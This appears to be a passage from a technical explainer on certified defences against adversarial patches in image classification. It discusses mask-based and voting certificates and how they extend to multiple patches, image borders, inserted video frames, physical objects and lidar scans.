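PatchCleanser's proof extends to two patches by replacing each mask with a pair of masks. The classifier must then be right under every combination of up to four masks, and a set of 36 masks gives 66,711 such combinations. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for a single patch covering 2% of the image but 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each, even though the attacker changes the same number of pixels in both cases.

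The patch's shape also matters, because an attacker who may use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture can choose a long, thin one that no small square mask would hide. Xiang and colleagues proved that every such rectangle fits inside at least one of six, ranging from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels. With masks for all six, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares alone.

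To cover two patches, strip voting has to assume the attacker can reach twice as many strips. With 19-pixel strips, two patches 48 pixels wide can touch 132 strips, so the lead would have to exceed 264 votes, but there are only 224. Zhou and colleagues found that a voting defence certified no pictures against two patches of that size, and PatchCURE certified none either.

### Borders, added frames and solid objects

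For other kinds of visible attack, the proofs show what a certificate would require, but only measurements could show how many inputs would pass.

Safety is easier to guarantee against a border than against a patch, because cropping removes the border. If a site always cuts 4 pixels from each side, the attacker can add a border 0 to 4 pixels wide, and each width leaves a different crop. The picture is safe from these borders if the model labels all five crops correctly. Shrinking the picture before cropping blurs the border inwards, so the site has to cut more. The usual patch certificates don't help, because the smallest square that contains a border is the whole picture, and the border's top and bottom edges touch every vertical strip.

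Added frames allow a version of strip voting. Suppose a model labels every run of $L$ consecutive frames and the runs vote. Inserting a block of $a$ frames breaks up at most $L-1$ of the original runs and creates up to $a+L-1$ runs that contain an added frame. The label is safe if its lead is more than

$$a+2(L-1)$$

With two frames inserted into a 26-frame video, runs of 16 frames give only 11 votes, so the required lead of more than 32 is impossible. Runs of four frames give 23 votes and require a lead of more than 8, but each run shows less of the movement. The argument also requires the model to use every frame. If a video-language model samples a few evenly spaced frames, an insertion changes which original frames it receives.

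A solid object in front of a camera counts as a patch if its image, shadow and reflections all fit inside the stated square and the rest of the picture stays exactly the same. A real camera may break the second condition, for instance by lowering its exposure when a bright object appears, which darkens the whole scene. Masking also doesn't help when the pattern covers the object to be recognized, as it did on Athalye's turtle, because hiding the pattern hides the object too.

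A laser scanner comes closer to meeting the conditions, because an object changes only the pulses that hit it. In a range image with 1,024 columns, a piece of cardboard 30 cm wide at a distance of 5 metres blocks about ten columns, whatever its shape or material. The column masks from Demasked Smoothing could hide those columns if a network could fill in the missing parts of the scan. A model that works on raw points could leave out the points in the same directions. However, Zhu's group used three pieces of cardboard, so the certificate would have to cover three patches. Each piece would also block twice as many columns at half the distance.

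Attacks on stored scans can change points anywhere in the scan, so hiding a few columns doesn't stop them. Voting can still give a guarantee if the attacker changes few points. Suppose a fixed rule sorts the points into groups by their coordinates, and a model labels the scene from each group separately. Adding or deleting a point then affects one group's vote, and moving a point affects at most two. But Mahima's strongest deletion attack removed 9% of the points, which would be 9,000 points in a scan of 100,000. To withstand that many deletions, the vote would need more than 18,000 groups, with five or six points in each.
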